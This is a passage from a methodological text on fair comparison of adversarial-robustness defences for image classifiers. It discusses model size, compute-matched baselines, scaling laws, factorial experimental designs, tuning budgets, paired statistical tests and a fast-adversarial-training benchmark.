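Later studies measured the effect of size with better stopping rules. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust despite robust overfitting. When Pang and colleagues replaced WRN-34-10 with WRN-34-20 at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, robust accuracy rose from 52.19% to 53.26%. Gowal and colleagues measured a rise of 1.73 points from the same change, in a grid of twelve networks trained with the same PGD recipe.

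| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The largest network was 2.44 points more robust than the smallest. With 500,000 extra photographs, the difference was 2.73 points. Repeated runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of 0.23, so neighbouring cells are too noisy to rank, but robustness clearly increases with network size overall.

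The grid also shows that parameter counts are an imperfect measure of size. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 both have about 146 million parameters, and Gowal and colleagues report that both took about five hours to train. WRN-46-15, the deeper network, was 0.96 points more robust without the extra photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them. WRN-46-10, which has about 65 million parameters, did about as well as WRN-28-20. A difference in depth can therefore separate two arms with equal parameter counts by nearly as much as the choice between PGD training and TRADES does.

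*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) found the same pattern at equal computation. Deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, and the best ratio of depth to width was 7 to 3. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use the same architecture in both arms. If the new method needs a different one, the baseline should get the best shape available for the same amount of computation.

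Training settings that suit one model size may also work poorly for another. When Gowal and colleagues added extra photographs, the cosine learning-rate schedule worked better than the stepped one for networks larger than WRN-28-10, but the stepped schedule worked better for WRN-28-10. Researchers who tune settings on a small network and report results on a large one should recheck at least the learning-rate schedule and weight decay at the larger size.

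### A record that owed half its gain to size

Gowal and colleagues combined their best choices in a WRN-70-16 trained with extra photographs and reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous record of 59.53%. But the previous record came from a WRN-28-10, which has about one seventh as many parameters. A WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with their new recipe scored 62.80%.

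6.35 = 3.27 (new recipe on WRN-28-10) + 3.08 (WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16)

Almost half of the record gain therefore came from the larger network. The paper reports this openly and calls the 3.27 points the gain "at equal model size". Both networks in that comparison are WRN-28-10s, but the new one also had averaged weights, the smooth activation function SiLU, a newly selected set of photographs and a larger share of photographs in each batch.

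Gowal and colleagues tested each of these four changes separately, using PGD training with extra photographs. Weight averaging added 0.73 points, SiLU 1.13, the new photographs 0.71 and the larger share 0.95. The total, 3.52, is slightly more than the 3.27-point gain. Effects measured separately needn't add up when the changes are combined, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, ordinary training choices seem enough to explain the gain at equal model size without a new defence, and both records used the TRADES loss. Gowal and colleagues describe their result as an accumulation of small factors.

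Model size contributed much less to the record set without extra photographs. The new WRN-70-16 scored 57.20%, against 53.74% for the previous best, a gain of 3.46 points. The previous best was a WRN-34-20, and the new recipe gained 3.12 points on that same architecture, which leaves 0.34 points for size. Because the contribution of size depends on how large the previous record-holder was, a reader has to check that model's size for each record.

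### Counting operations instead of parameters

The computation needed to train a model depends on the number of operations, which a parameter count doesn't measure. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that a WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion operations for one forward pass on one image. That is about 290 operations per parameter, because the network applies each filter at many positions in the image. WRN-70-16 has nearly the same ratio, so models in this family with equal parameter counts need roughly equal computation per image.

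A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary weight update takes the equivalent of three forward passes per image. If every PGD step also needs a full forward and backward pass, ten-step PGD training takes the equivalent of 33 forward passes, or eleven times as much compute. The true multiple is probably a little lower, because PGD needs gradients for the image but not for the weights. TRADES adds a little more, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that it raised the compute per epoch by a factor of 1.3 with one attack step and 1.08 with ten.

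If a defence doubles the computation used in training, it should be compared with a baseline that is also allowed twice the computation. Doubling the baseline's training epochs would match the computation but can make the baseline worse. The scores below come from Gowal and colleagues' PGD training experiments that used no extra data. The computation figures are estimates based on the operation counts above.

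| Change to the baseline | Training cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: WRN-28-10, ten attack steps, 200 epochs | 1 | 50.80% |
| 100 epochs | 0.5 | 49.89% |
| 400 epochs | 2 | 50.16% |
| 16 attack steps | 1.5 | 51.31% |
| WRN-46-10 | 1.8 | 52.02% |
| WRN-28-20 | 4 | 51.78% |
| WRN-46-15 | 4 | 52.74% |

Doubling the epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points, while a deeper network that used slightly less computation than the longer training raised it by 1.22. A one-point gain from a new defence that needs twice the computation of PGD training is therefore not enough to show that the defence is a good use of that computation. With extra photographs, the best training length rose from 200 epochs to 400, and 800 epochs gave worse results. The experimenter should use the baseline's computing budget in whichever way works best on held-out images.

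Extra epochs or attack steps don't change the number of operations the trained network needs to classify an image, whereas using WRN-46-10 multiplies it by about 1.8. A paper should report the computation used for training and for inference (classifying an image) separately, because a method can reduce one by increasing the other.

Raising the resolution of a convolutional network's input increases computation but not the number of parameters, because the filters stay the same size. Doubling an image's height and width roughly quadruples the operations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, report that enlarging the input images can raise both clean and robust accuracy on networks such as ResNet-18. They also enlarged the internal feature maps by reducing the stride, the distance a filter moves between positions.

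Their explanation is that most of these networks average each feature map before the final classification. If a perturbation changes the map's H × W entries independently, with an average change of zero, much of the change cancels. The probability that the average moves by γ or more is then at most

2 · exp( −2HWγ² / (b − a)² )

where a and b are the smallest and largest possible changes to an entry. Doubling both H and W halves the γ that gives the same bound, provided that a and b stay the same. But an attacker chooses a perturbation whose effects add up instead of cancelling, so the bound doesn't cover PGD. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is strict, and the practical case rests on their experiments. To show that resolution itself is responsible, one would compare the enlarged network with a deeper one that has the same number of operations.

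Some methods spend the extra computation only at test time, for example by classifying several altered copies of each image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from extra test-time computation, mostly on small vision-language models, provided that training had prepared the models to use it. A method that runs a network ten times per image should be compared with a baseline that also gets ten passes, or with a single network that uses ten times as much computation. The attack also has to account for all ten passes, since attacking only one would make the method look stronger than it is.

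### Ensembles and added modules

An ensemble of two WRN-28-10s has about 73 million parameters and takes twice as much computation to train and run as one of them. In the grid above, a single WRN-46-10 with 65 million parameters gained 1.22 points over a WRN-28-10. A two-network ensemble therefore has to gain more than about 1.2 points over a single WRN-28-10 to beat using a larger network.

An ensemble defence needs two controls because it involves two claims. A single network that uses the same total computation tests whether an ensemble is a good use of that computation. An ensemble of ordinary PGD-trained networks tests whether the new way of training or combining the members improves on plain averaging. If a paper's only baseline is a single WRN-28-10, its results can't support either claim.

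An alternative that needs less compute can make a good third control. In the CutMix experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, averaging the weights within one training run gave robust accuracy 1.15 points higher than averaging the predictions of two networks, with half the compute for both training and inference.

Added modules raise a similar problem, although many are too small for their parameters to matter. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a module called A3, which learns a mask over a network's internal channels and scales the signals down at test time. During training it also amplifies the signals, and two additional losses use the amplified version as a bad example to move away from.

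On a ResNet-18, the module's main weight matrix should have 512 × 512 entries, about 2% of the network's parameters, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain. The two additional losses are a more serious confound. One of them trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, much as TRADES does, and this might help even without the module.

Two extra arms could separate these causes. One would train the network with the module but only the original loss, and the other would train the plain network with a penalty on the difference between its clean and attacked outputs. Gonçalves and colleagues report ablations that support both the amplifying and the attenuating parts of their method, but testing whether the module is necessary requires the plain network with the extra penalty.

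The choice of attack affects the size of the gain even more. A3 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.54 points under twenty-step PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by only 3.00 points under AutoAttack (from 44.28% to 47.28%). Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, raised accuracy by 0.90 and 2.18 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.88 and 0.63 points under AutoAttack. As with MeanSparse, a fair test also needs an attack designed for the module. A3's mask uses random noise, at least during training. If the noise stays on at test time, the attack has to average over it.

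Even the three-point gain under AutoAttack is small compared with what ordinary training choices can add on the same architecture. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging added about six points to PGD training on a ResNet-18. This suggests testing the module on a baseline that already uses weight averaging. It doesn't show that A3 is worse than weight averaging, because the recipes differ in other ways.

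### Transformers against convolutional networks

Around 2021, several papers reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Transformers split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these papers compared a transformer of about 86 million parameters with a ResNet-50 of about 25 million, and that the models also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs.

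Bai and colleagues instead compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%, and both scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They then trained both networks adversarially at that radius, using a single PGD step to save computation.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
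|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 35.50% |

The transformer led by 9.09 points when each network used its usual activation function. Replacing ReLU with GELU in the ResNet-50 removed the whole gap, so the earlier finding in favour of transformers had depended on the choice of activation function, which is unrelated to attention. GELU adds no parameters, although Debenedetti and colleagues note that it needs about 1.5 times as much memory as ReLU.

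Only the activation function matched in the final comparison, because the two architectures couldn't share the rest of the recipe. The ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and was unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. When Bai and colleagues gave the transformer the convolutional recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, slightly below the 32.3% of the ResNet-50 with ReLU. The transformer won, tied or narrowly lost depending on the recipe. Tuning each architecture separately is fairer here than giving both the same settings, but the experiment then compares each architecture together with its recipe.

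Later work suggests that the nine-point effect of GELU may also depend on the training attack. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that switching an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU raised its robust accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point. Gowal and colleagues mention earlier evidence that smooth activations help when the training attack takes few steps, and Bai and colleagues used a one-step attack. A comparison of architectures should therefore include a multi-step training attack, even if only for the final two candidates. Huang adds that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift parameters of the batch-normalisation layers.

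Bai and colleagues found an even larger confound with patch attacks, in which the attacker covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But the transformer's training had included CutMix, whose pasted patches resemble the attack. Adding CutMix raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. The transformer kept an advantage on naturally difficult and corrupted photographs, which Bai and colleagues attribute mainly to its architecture.

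More recent comparisons haven't settled the question for adversarial attacks. *Defense That Attacks*, for example, trained the two model families with different schedules and stopping rules. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that attention itself makes a network more robust to small worst-case perturbations.

### Comparing methods along a scaling curve

Comparing methods at a single model size can mislead, because the method that is better at 36 million parameters may be worse at 267 million. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that experiments on language models at a few fixed sizes support only limited conclusions. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can plot a scaling curve for each method by training models at several compute budgets and plotting the best robust accuracy at each budget. The vertical distance between two curves is the gain in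 robust accuracy at the same compute budget, and the horizontal distance is the computation that the better method saves in reaching the same accuracy. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on the compute budget.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks to estimate such a curve. They varied the network's size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million generated images. After dividing the range of computation into 19 bins and keeping the best network in each, they fitted

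accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01

with an R² of 0.76, which means that the curve accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to about 61.4%. Read the other way, a defence that raises accuracy from 60% to 61% at no extra cost is worth about five times as much computation. That figure is very rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would give a factor of three, and 0.005 would give 27.

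The curve predicts poorly outside the recipes that produced it. According to the formula, going from 60% to 70% accuracy would take about five million times as much computation. But Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% earlier in 2023 with the same WRN-70-16 architecture, five times as many epochs and better generated images. The formula therefore describes the effect of adding computation to a fairly fixed set of methods, and a better recipe can shift the whole curve upwards. The formula also has no upper limit, so with enough computation it would predict an accuracy above 100%.

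The study has other weaknesses, some of which Debenedetti and colleagues point out. They ran each configuration once, so they have no confidence intervals. They couldn't reproduce a published result of 63.58%, reaching only 59.92% with what they believed was the same set-up. That 3.66-point difference is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in computation on their curve, so curves from two laboratories aren't comparable unless both can reproduce a common baseline. They also used weight averaging in the 400-epoch runs but not in the 100-epoch runs, so their data can't separate its effect from that of longer training.

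*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used a more informative formula. They trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on generated datasets of 5 to 100 million images. For images of a given quality, they modelled the loss under attack as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The A term is the loss that a larger network could remove, the B term is what more images could remove, and E is what remains however much one spends. Poorer images raise both B and E.

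In their experiments, training took about 7,822 × N × D operations. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which 290 operations per parameter, multiplied by three for an ordinary update and by the factor of nine they give for adversarial training, comes to about 7,830. With a fixed budget, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a small percentage increase in N reduces the loss as much as the same percentage increase in D. The best N then grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best D as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the budget, the best network is about three times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

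By this rule, the 267-million-parameter network behind the earlier 70.69% record used its training computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters. The smaller network could process about 3.4 times as many images, and it scored 71.59%. A comparison at equal training computation can therefore favour the smaller network, even though larger networks do better in a grid with a fixed number of epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that halving the best network's size requires only about 10% more training computation, which is often worthwhile for a faster network.

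Their forecast of the limits is less certain than these comparisons. If the generated images were perfect, the fitted curve would level off at about 90% robust accuracy, close to the human score on attacked images. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Perfect generated images do not exist, and the forecast extends far beyond the range of the experiments. It also depends on the choice of formula. For one of their image generators, a simple power law with no floor predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while under the formula above the loss can never fall below 0.56.

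### The record networks and their sizes

The networks with the highest published scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 differ greatly in size, and nearly all the recent ones were trained on generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2020 | 267 million | Photographs | 65.88% |
| WRN-70-16, 2023 | 267 million | Generated | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, 2024 | 79 million | Generated | 71.59% |
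| WRN-94-16, 2024 | About 366 million | Generated | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | About 366 million | Generated | 75.28% |

Both of the top RobustBench entries described earlier use WRN-94-16, a very large network. AutoAttack overstates the robustness of the MeanSparse version, so the highest well-supported robust accuracy is 73.71%.

The two 2024 networks without MeanSparse came from the same team and used similar recipes, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much computation further progress by scaling requires. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the larger one on 500 million images, counting repeats. By their formula, this took about seven times as much computation as training the smaller one, and robust accuracy was 2.12 points higher. A new defence that reached 73.71% on a WRN-82-8 with no more training computation than the smaller network used would be a substantial advance,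 although it would only tie the record.

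## Designing and analysing the full comparison

A new defence usually differs from its baseline in several of these settings at once, and some settings change one another's effects. A single plan therefore has to cover them together. It is best written before any training, in this order:

1. State the claim in one sentence, naming the baseline, the threat model and the training data.
2. List the factors, meaning the settings that will vary on purpose, and fix everything else.
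3. Choose the arms.
4. Give every arm the same tuning budget, using held-out images only.
5. Fix the attack, the test images, the checkpoint rule and the one comparison that will decide the claim.
6. Train each arm with several random seeds.

Suppose the claim is that a new loss gives higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without extra data. Four factors could plausibly change whether this holds.

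| Factor | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | PGD training | New loss |
| Regularisation | Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Augmentation with averaging | Standard crops, current weights | CutMix, averaged weights |
| Network size | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with layers twice as wide |

A factorial design includes every combination of settings, here 2⁴ = 16 arms. Five seeds per arm make 80 runs. The seed determines the random initial weights, image order and crops. Pan and Yao report 6,954 seconds for one PGD training run on a ResNet-18, so 80 runs take about 155 GPU-hours. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation, so if half the runs use the wider network, the total rises to about 386 GPU-hours, or more if the new loss is slower than PGD training.

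CutMix and weight averaging share a factor because CutMix helps much more when the weights are averaged. The design therefore can't separate their effects. Splitting them into two factors would double the number of arms to 32.

If the claim compared the defence with ordinary training instead of PGD training, the low setting of the defence factor would be an undefended network. All eight undefended arms would then score about zero at 8/255, whatever their weight decay. Because those scores can't fall below zero, any benefit of weight decay in the defended arms would show up as an equally large interaction with the defence. Testing at a smaller radius, where the undefended arms still differ, avoids this.

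### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of the defence is the average score of the eight arms with the new loss minus the average of the eight arms without it. Every run contributes to this difference, which is the great advantage of a factorial design. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as in several of the repeated experiments above, the standard errors are:

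- two single arms, five seeds each: 0.25 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.16 points
- a main effect, 40 runs against 40: 0.25 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.06 points
- a two-factor interaction: twice the main effect's error, or 0.11 points

The same 80 runs also give equally precise main effects for weight decay, augmentation with averaging, and size.

However, a main effect is an average over recipes, and it may not match the effect in any of them. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, CutMix lost 1.13 points with current weights and gained 3.06 with averaged weights. Its main effect is the average of the two, a gain of just under one point, which neither kind of weights produced.

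Regression output can obscure this problem. If the analyst codes each factor as 0 for low and 1 for high and includes the interactions, the coefficient for CutMix is −1.13, which is its effect when the other factor is low. Coding the settings as −½ and +½ gives the main effect instead. Both numbers are correct, but they differ by about two points, so a table that lists "the effect of CutMix" without the coding is ambiguous.

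The most useful number for judging a defence is usually its effect under the strong recipe, since few people would deploy a network trained with a poor weight decay and no averaging. Averaged over the two network sizes, this effect compares only ten runs with ten and has a standard error of 0.11 points. If the new loss gains two points under the weak recipe and nothing under the strong one, its main effect will look respectable even though a well-trained baseline does just as well.

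Four factors produce 15 effects: four main effects, six two-factor interactions, four three-factor interactions and one four-factor interaction. If none were real and the analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, there would be a better-than-even chance of at least one "significant" result. The plan therefore specifies the deciding comparison in advance. The other effects are worth reporting, but only as leads for a further experiment.

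### Why credit depends on the order of removal

Papers often explain a gain by removing components one after another and crediting each with the accuracy lost when it is removed. The CutMix experiment, in which the full recipe beat the starting one by 3.84 points, shows how much each component's credit depends on the order of removal.

| Removed first | Points lost | Removed second | Further points lost |
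|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 3.06 | Averaging | 0.78 |
| Averaging | 4.97 | CutMix | −1.13 |

Averaging accounts for 0.78 points of the gain if the components are added in one order and 4.97 points in the other. CutMix therefore appears to be either the main source of the gain, at 3.06 points, or slightly harmful, at −1.13. The contributions add up to 3.84 points in both cases, so checking the total doesn't show that they depend on the order.

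One remedy is to average each component's credit over all 24 possible orders of the four components. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is 2.88 points for averaging and 0.96 for CutMix. The 16 arms of the full design provide every score needed to calculate it. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the gain, but predicting the effect of adding CutMix to a particular recipe requires the individual scores.

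The problem is common in fast adversarial training, where new methods often combine several changes. For example, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) combines single-step training with a new regulariser and automatic weight averaging. Attributing a gain to the regulariser requires at least four arms: single-step training alone, with the regulariser, with weight averaging, and with both.

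### Smaller designs and what they miss

Few groups have enough compute to run 16 arms with five seeds each. The running times below assume that every run takes as long as PGD training on a ResNet-18.

| Design | Arms | Runs | GPU-hours | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 16 | 80 | 155 | Effects of settings outside the four factors |
| Half of the factorial | 8 | 40 | 77 | Which of two paired interactions is real |
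| Full recipe and four removals | 5 | 25 | 48 | Any interaction |
| Defence crossed with weak or strong recipe | 4 | 20 | 39 | Which part of the recipe matters |

The half design keeps the eight arms in which an even number of factors are at their high setting. You can still estimate every main effect, provided three-factor interactions are negligible, but the design mixes the two-factor interactions in pairs. For instance, you can't separate the interaction between defence and weight decay from the one between augmentation and size, because the two have the same sign in every arm.

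The half design can easily mislead because it can't separate the interaction between augmentation and model size from the one between the defence and weight decay. With averaged weights, CutMix gained 1.76 points on a ResNet-18 and 3.06 on a WRN-28-10, so its interaction with size was 1.30 points. If the augmentation factor behaved like this, the half design would show a 1.30-point interaction between the defence and weight decay even if those two factors didn't interact. An experimenter who has reason to expect a particular interaction should avoid pairing it with another that is likely to be large.

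Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, recommend the removal design. Their example uses four runs, one with PGD training, weight decay and random cropping together, and three that each leave out one of these components. A full factorial design would need eight runs, adding the four with only one component or none. Without those four, nobody can tell whether weight decay or cropping alone would have been enough. If either would, both would look unimportant, because removing one leaves the other in place.

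For a single claim about a defence, though, the right removal test compares the full recipe with and without the new loss. Using all the runs on those two arms can be sensible. The crossed design in the bottom row takes slightly more compute and also shows whether a gain shrinks as the recipe improves. It's probably the best choice for a group that can do only about 20 runs.

### An equal tuning budget

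Tuning can take more runs than the experiment itself. Ten trial runs for each of the 16 arms would be 160 runs, twice the 80 in the final experiment. Weight decay is a factor in this design and stays fixed, but the learning rate, the averaging rate and the strength of the new loss still need tuning.

A comparison can tune one method over more settings than another without this being obvious. Alfadly and colleagues proposed a regulariser to replace noise augmentation. For augmentation, they tried 20 combinations of noise level and number of noisy copies on each dataset. For the regulariser, they list seven strengths and nine noise levels, which allow up to 63 combinations. They gave the regulariser extra noise levels because those levels were too large to use in augmentation. But even at the five levels both methods shared, the regulariser had 35 combinations and augmentation had 20.

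Luck alone would explain little of the advantage of a wider search. If every setting were equally good and scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of 63 trials would beat the best of 20 by only about 0.1 points on average. The larger risk is that the wider search finds a much better setting for one method, while the narrower search misses one for the other.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials isn't always fair, because a method with three settings of its own needs more trials than a method with one. It's reasonable to fix the total GPU-hours for each arm, search the same ranges for the shared settings, and allow the budget to be divided differently for each method. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, the search should continue beyond it.

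The results shouldn't include the best score from the search. Under the same assumption, the best of ten equally good trials would score about 0.4 points above their true average. Retraining the model at the chosen setting with fresh seeds, and reporting those scores instead, removes this bias.

### Test images, paired tests and seeds

A score measured on a finite set of images has a sampling error of

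√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the accuracy and n the number of images. At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1.6 points on 1,000. A 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with anything from 47% to 53%.

Treating two networks' errors as independent gives their difference an error of 0.7 points on the full test set. That is too pessimistic, because both networks face the same images and mostly succeed or fail together. A paired test uses only the images on which they disagree. Suppose the new network alone is right on 500 images, the baseline alone is right on 400, and they agree on the other 9,100. The lead is 100 images, or one point. Its error is about √(500 + 400) = 30 images, or 0.3 points, so the lead is more than three standard errors. McNemar's test makes the same calculation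 by squaring the lead and dividing by the number of disagreements:

(500 − 400)² / (500 + 400) = 11.1

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On 1,000 images with the same proportions, the lead would be ten images with a standard error of 9.5, which is very weak evidence of a difference. The test requires each network's result on every image, which a paper can publish in a small file.

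McNemar's test compares two trained networks, not two training methods. A different seed gives a different network, so the one-point lead may come from a lucky run. Comparing the methods requires several seeds per arm, with each run's score counted as one observation. If the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, five seeds per arm give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. Detecting a quarter of a point with the same reliability takes about 17 seeds per arm.

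Adding seeds doesn't reduce the error from the test images, since every run uses the same ones. A bootstrap can include the error from both seeds and images. It repeatedly draws a random sample of each, with replacement, and recomputes the difference between the arms. The spread of these differences is the combined uncertainty. Both arms must use the same sample of images each time, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

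The plan should also specify how to handle runs that collapse. Dropping them makes an unstable method look reliable, and averaging two good runs with one failed run gives a score that doesn't represent any of the three networks. It's better to publish every score and report the failure rate separately.

### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

A defence that gains one point of robust accuracy but loses three points of clean accuracy may only have traded one for the other, which the baseline could also have done. Alfadly and colleagues dealt with this by discarding every network whose clean accuracy was more than a small tolerance below the baseline's, then comparing the most robust remaining network for each method.

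The rule is sensible, but the tolerance has to be small and the same for every network and dataset. Their tolerance was 0.39 points for a small network on CIFAR-10. For a larger network, their regularised models were within 1.68 points of the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 4.83 on CIFAR-100. A gap of almost five points is large enough for a model to trade a lot of clean accuracy for robustness.

It's usually better to compare curves. Most defences have a setting that controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, such as β in TRADES or the training radius in PGD training. The experimenter trains each method at several values of this setting and plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

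The small TRADES network from the original paper gives two points for such a curve. It had 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. A new method with 84.0% clean and 49.0% robust accuracy on the same network would lead by 4.3 percentage points in robust accuracy if compared with β = 1, and trail by 1.6 if compared with β = 5. A straight line between the two TRADES results gives 48.1% robust accuracy at 84.0% clean accuracy, which would put the new method about 0.9 points ahead. The true curve may bend, so the last step would be to train TRADES at a β that gives close to 84% clean accuracy.

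### The FastAT Benchmark and its two baselines

The benchmark by Pan and Yao uses the same network, training settings and data for every method. The table shows nine of the benchmark's 21 CIFAR-10 rows, with means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Fifty-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
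| PGD training with averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 2,876 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 s |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 s |
| FGSM training | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |
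| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s |

All the methods in the table are fast except the two rows for PGD training. NuAT penalises predictions that change in the neighbourhood of an image. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that single-step perturbations carry information about the label, which a network can exploit instead of becoming robust. The paper's method, LIET, removes that information during training.

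LIET and NuAT outperform the standard defence, PGD training, only when it is used without averaging. Compared with plain PGD training, LIET scores 5.66 points higher and NuAT 5.77, and both take well under half the time. Compared with PGD training with averaging, LIET scores 0.50 points lower and NuAT 0.39.

The averaged row is the right one if the fast methods also used averaging. The paper's statement that every method received averaging and label smoothing can't be literally true, because PGD training has separate rows with and without averaging. The memory figures suggest that plain PGD training was the exception, since it used 1.30 GB and every other method used at least 1.39 GB. The memory gap between the two PGD rows is almost the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, as expected if the extra memory holds copies of the weights.

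It is less clear whether plain PGD training used label smoothing. Smoothing tends to inflate PGD scores relative to AutoAttack, and the gap between the two attacks is only 1.98 points for plain PGD training, compared with at least 3.68 for every other method. This suggests it had no smoothing, but on CIFAR-100 its gap doesn't stand out. If plain PGD training lacked both averaging and smoothing, the 6.16 points between the two PGD rows are the joint effect of adding them.

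The code can show whether the 44.33% result used averaging and smoothing. According to the project page by Pan and Yao, each run loads one file of common settings and another for the method. Anyone who wants to cite the result should look for these two techniques in both files, then check that the training script uses them.

Plain PGD training also looks weak by outside standards. It scores 48.35% under ten-step PGD, whereas Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% with a ResNet-18, also choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 held-out images. The benchmark uses a smooth learning-rate schedule, but Rice and colleagues did best with a stepped one. Although the set-ups differ in other details too, a gap of almost five points suggests that the shared recipe doesn't suit PGD training without averaging.

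LIET's deficit of 0.50 points against averaged PGD training is about four standard errors, given the variation between seeds. NuAT's deficit of 0.39 points is 2.9 standard errors. That is borderline, because with only three runs per arm the 5% threshold is about 2.8. The 0.11-point difference between NuAT and LIET is too small to rank them.

Considering clean accuracy as well changes the conclusions again. Averaged PGD training beats both LIET and NuAT on clean and robust accuracy, and its only disadvantage is that it takes longer. GAT has nearly the same clean accuracy as plain PGD training and 4.82 points more robust accuracy. Compared with averaged PGD training, GAT has 1.34 points less robust accuracy but 2.74 points more clean accuracy, so neither is better on both measures.

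Some of the lower rows show how the evaluation rules affect a result. Plain FGSM training is known for collapsing to almost no robustness, yet here it keeps 37.28%. The shared checkpoint rule probably selected weights from before the collapse, which would also fit the model's low clean accuracy.

ELLE, which encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, has an average of 32.46% and a standard deviation of 25.27, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. The same arithmetic suggests that the low run scored about 47% under ten-step PGD. The benchmark's checkpoints were selected using that attack, so the one selected for this run apparently only looked robust. With a single seed, ELLE would have seemed either decent or useless, depending on the seed.

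The choice of attack also affects the results in the upper rows. LIET beats averaged PGD training by 1.80 points under fifty-step PGD but trails it under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under fifty-step PGD.

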